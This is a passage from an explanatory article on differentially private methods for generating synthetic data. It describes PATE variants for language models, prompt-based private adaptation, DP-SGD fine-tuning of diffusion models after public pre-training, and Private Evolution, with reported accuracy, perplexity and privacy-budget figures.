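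The independent benchmark by Chung and colleagues ranks SMP-LoRA among the best methods overall, but its results for skin photographs show no gain in privacy. The attack targets a classifier trained on the synthetic images. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 5.9% of the training photographs for SMP-LoRA, 4.4% for plain LoRA and 5.6% for a classifier trained on the real photographs. The collection has only 924 photographs, so these differences amount to a handful of images. The benchmark also doesn't attack the generators themselves, to which SMP-LoRA is applied.

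### Teachers that predict the next word

*SeqPATE* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) changes most of PATE's steps to cope with a language model's large vocabulary:

1. A public language model, GPT-2, completes public sentence openings into full sentences. These replace PATE's public unlabelled examples.
2. At each word of these sentences, 2,000 teachers give a probability for every possible next word. Each teacher is a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on its own slice of the private text.
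3. The program adds up the teachers' probabilities, adds Gaussian noise, and keeps only the words that the student model already considers likely.
4. The student learns to match the result, and also learns the word that GPT-2 wrote.

When the student already ranks GPT-2's word highly, it doesn't query the teachers, which saves privacy budget. Neither this choice nor the shortlist in step 3 uses any of that budget, because both depend only on the student.

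The shortlist matters because the noise is large. One record can change only one teacher's probabilities, which moves the totals by a distance of at most √2. Suppose the student asks about 10,000 words at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Each word's total, which can be at most 2,000, then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 220, or 0.11 in the average probability. The largest increase from noise alone would be about 0.46 among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 words, compared with about 0.25 on a shortlist of 50.

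Tian and colleagues tested the method on customer-service dialogues about flights and on sentences from the European Parliament. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. BLEU-4 measures how many four-word runs match the real text, so higher is better.

| Model | Dialogues: perplexity | Dialogues: BLEU-4 | Parliament: perplexity | Parliament: BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
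| Private text, no protection | 3.88 | 17.16 | 23.25 | 0.86 |
| SeqPATE, ε = 3 | 8.00 | 3.24 | 33.92 | 0.61 |
| DP-SGD with large batches, ε = 3 | 11.17 | 1.54 | 35.77 | 0.57 |
| Public text only | 19.39 | 0.25 | 45.40 | 0.52 |

SeqPATE outperforms DP-SGD on both datasets but does far worse than the unprotected model on the dialogues. Replacing its averaged probabilities with PATE's original voting raised perplexity on the dialogues from 8.00 to 11.96, which is worse than DP-SGD. But above ε = 10, DP-SGD does better, because the student never learns everything the teachers have learned.

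SeqPATE also protects a person who appears many times. The owner can give all of one customer's text to one teacher, which worked for 96.6% of the customers in the dialogues. The customer's name then affects only that teacher, however often it occurs, whereas under DP-SGD the privacy loss grows with every occurrence. At an average ε of 3 per name, SeqPATE's perplexity was 10.1, against 13.4 for the best version of DP-SGD.

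Another difficulty is preserving variety, since several next words are often equally good. *Hot PATE* (2023) addresses this for synthetic records. Each teacher supplies a probability distribution over next words, and the program samples from a private combination of these distributions. This is meant to suppress details that identify one person while keeping rare but valid patterns, the kind PATE-GAN lost when it stopped producing eights.

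### Teachers made from prompts

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, avoid training teachers. A language model can learn a task from an example in its prompt, such as a film review labelled "positive", but the example can leak. When Duan and colleagues put one private example in a prompt for GPT-3, a membership inference attack on that example had an average AUROC of 0.84.

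PromptPATE uses 200 copies of the same model as teachers and gives each copy different private examples. The teachers vote on labels for up to 500 public texts, with Gaussian noise added to the vote counts, and the program rejects texts on which they disagree. The owner then tries the labelled texts as prompt examples and publishes the prompt that works best on the remaining labelled texts. The table gives classification accuracy.

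| Task | No example in the prompt | PromptPATE | ε | Best private example, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 76.3% | 88.8% | 0.178 | 93.8% |
| News topics | 62.0% | 71.7% | 0.248 | 78.2% |
| Question types | 40.7% | 52.8% | 0.281 | 58.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 44.2% | 80.3% | 0.194 | 85.6% |

These budgets are far smaller than any at which a private GAN has done well. PromptPATE needs few answers from its teachers, since accuracy stopped improving after about 100 public texts. The teachers also agree most of the time, probably because they are all the same model, and each answer uses little of the privacy budget when they agree. In PATE-GAN, the votes get closer as the generator improves, so each answer uses more of the budget. PromptPATE's ε, like PATE's, depends on the private votes.

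The public texts don't have to match the private ones closely. Accuracy was still 74.6% when news articles were used as the public texts for the encyclopedia task.

PromptPATE produces a text-classification prompt rather than synthetic data. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) extends it to text generation. The teachers jointly write a private answer to each public input, and these input-answer pairs become the examples in the published prompt.

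Hanke and colleagues also found that the protection does not extend to the company that runs the model. The DP guarantee limits what users of the published prompt can learn, but the owner has to send the company each teacher's prompt, which contains private examples.

One study compared prompt methods with fine-tuning a locally run open model using DP-SGD, both at ε = 8. The prompt method in the table, DP-ICL, has no student, so about 100 teachers answer every question.

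| Task | Method | Score | Training cost | Cost of 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo | 95.9% | $0 | $138.00 |
| | DP-SGD on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 96.0% | $27.60 | $0.78 |
| Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-L) | DP-ICL on GPT-3 Davinci | 31.8 | $0 | $665.91 |
| | DP-SGD on BART-Large (355 million parameters) | 39.1 | $3.63 | $0.80 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary, and higher scores are better. The comparison and its prices date from 2024, but sending private examples to an outside company is just as risky with a newer model.

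PATE has spread much less in image generation. Chung and colleagues name only one PATE-based image generator in their 2025 survey, G-PATE, which is a GAN.

### Noisy training after a public head start

DP-SGD needed the least rebuilding. Dockhorn and colleagues' diffusion models, trained from scratch, did well on MNIST but had an FID of 97.7 on CIFAR-10. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023), Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues instead trained a network on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and then fine-tuned it on the private images with DP-SGD. The network had more than 80 million parameters, about 45 times as many as Dockhorn and colleagues' model.

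This brought the FID on CIFAR-10 down to 9.8. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images were 88.0% accurate, compared with 51.0% for the best earlier private method, which had also used ImageNet. Pre-training uses none of the privacy budget, and it leaves the model with less to learn during the noisy steps.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also adjusted the fine-tuning:

- They used batches of up to 32,768 images, so that the noise is small compared with the sum of the gradients.
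- They averaged the gradients of up to 128 variants of each image before clipping, with different crops, flips and noise levels. Quality kept improving with more variants, whereas Dockhorn and colleagues, who varied only the noise level, saw little gain beyond about 32.
- They trained more often at medium noise levels. Removing a little noise is much the same task for any picture, and so is turning pure noise into something roughly natural. What the picture shows is decided in between.

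A harder test used microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Classifiers trained on the synthetic tissue images were 91.1% accurate, against 96.5% for the best model trained on the real images without privacy protection, so a hospital may not need public images that resemble its own.

Generating more synthetic images causes no further privacy loss, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues raised accuracy by generating larger datasets and combining several classifiers. Tuning a classifier's settings on synthetic images showed the same trends as tuning them on the private ones, so the data's owner could choose those settings without using any of the privacy budget.

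Training fewer parameters also reduces the effect of noise. Duan and colleagues froze a language model, RoBERTa, and used DP-SGD to train only a few vectors placed in front of its input. The table gives classification accuracy at ε = 8.

| Parameters trained with DP-SGD | Film reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors only (under 10,000) | 92.3% | 75.2% |
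| Vectors at every layer (under 100,000) | 92.0% | 80.6% |
| LoRA (about 1.2 million) | 93.0% | 82.9% |
| Whole model (125 million) | 85.9% | 83.3% |

Training the whole model gave the worst result on the easy task. On the harder task, the worst result came from training only the input vectors, which have too few parameters to learn the task well.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models*, object that relying on public pre-training gives no rigorous guarantee. That criticism goes too far for the private records, because the DP proof covers the fine-tuning whatever the starting weights. It is fair for the people in the public data, whose records have no protection. Someone whose photograph is "public" on the web may never have meant to share it.

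Xu and colleagues also recount how an earlier method, DPGEN, was shown not to satisfy DP. DPGEN leaves training unchanged and randomises the direction of each generation step. Dockhorn and colleagues showed that DPGEN can choose only among records in its own dataset, so some outputs are impossible unless a particular patient's record is in the data. The exact label counts in PATE-GAN's first release violated DP in the same way.

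### Private Evolution: using only the outputs

Each of these methods needs access to the model's training, public examples from a similar field, or permission to show the model private records. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) describes a data owner who has none of these and can only send prompts to someone else's language model. It names Augmented Private Evolution, a text version of an earlier method for images, as the closest existing approach.

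Private Evolution works like selective breeding:

1. The generator makes a set of samples without any private data.
2. On its own computers, the owner finds the sample most similar to each private record and gives that sample one vote.
3. The owner adds random noise to the vote counts.
4. The samples with the most votes become parents, and the generator makes variations of them. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

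The votes act as a discriminator because they show which samples resemble the real data. Each record supplies one vote in this method, whereas each PATE teacher votes for a whole partition of the data. The company that runs the generator receives only samples chosen using noisy vote counts, so the DP guarantee also holds against the company, which PromptPATE can't offer.

Adding or removing one record changes one count by one in each round. For ten rounds with a total ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 12 votes is enough, regardless of the generator's size. That is little noise if a few hundred records vote for each sample. But with 10,000 patients and 1,000 samples, the average count is ten, less than the noise's standard deviation. The owner then has to use fewer samples or accept a largely random choice of parents. A sample that resembles only one unusual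 patient gets one vote, too few to distinguish from the noise. This protects that patient but also removes rare conditions from the synthetic data.

As in PATE-GAN, the generator also has to be able to produce something close to the private data. A large pre-trained model can produce a much wider range of outputs than an untrained GAN, but if its training data included nothing like a retinal scan, voting among its samples will not produce one.
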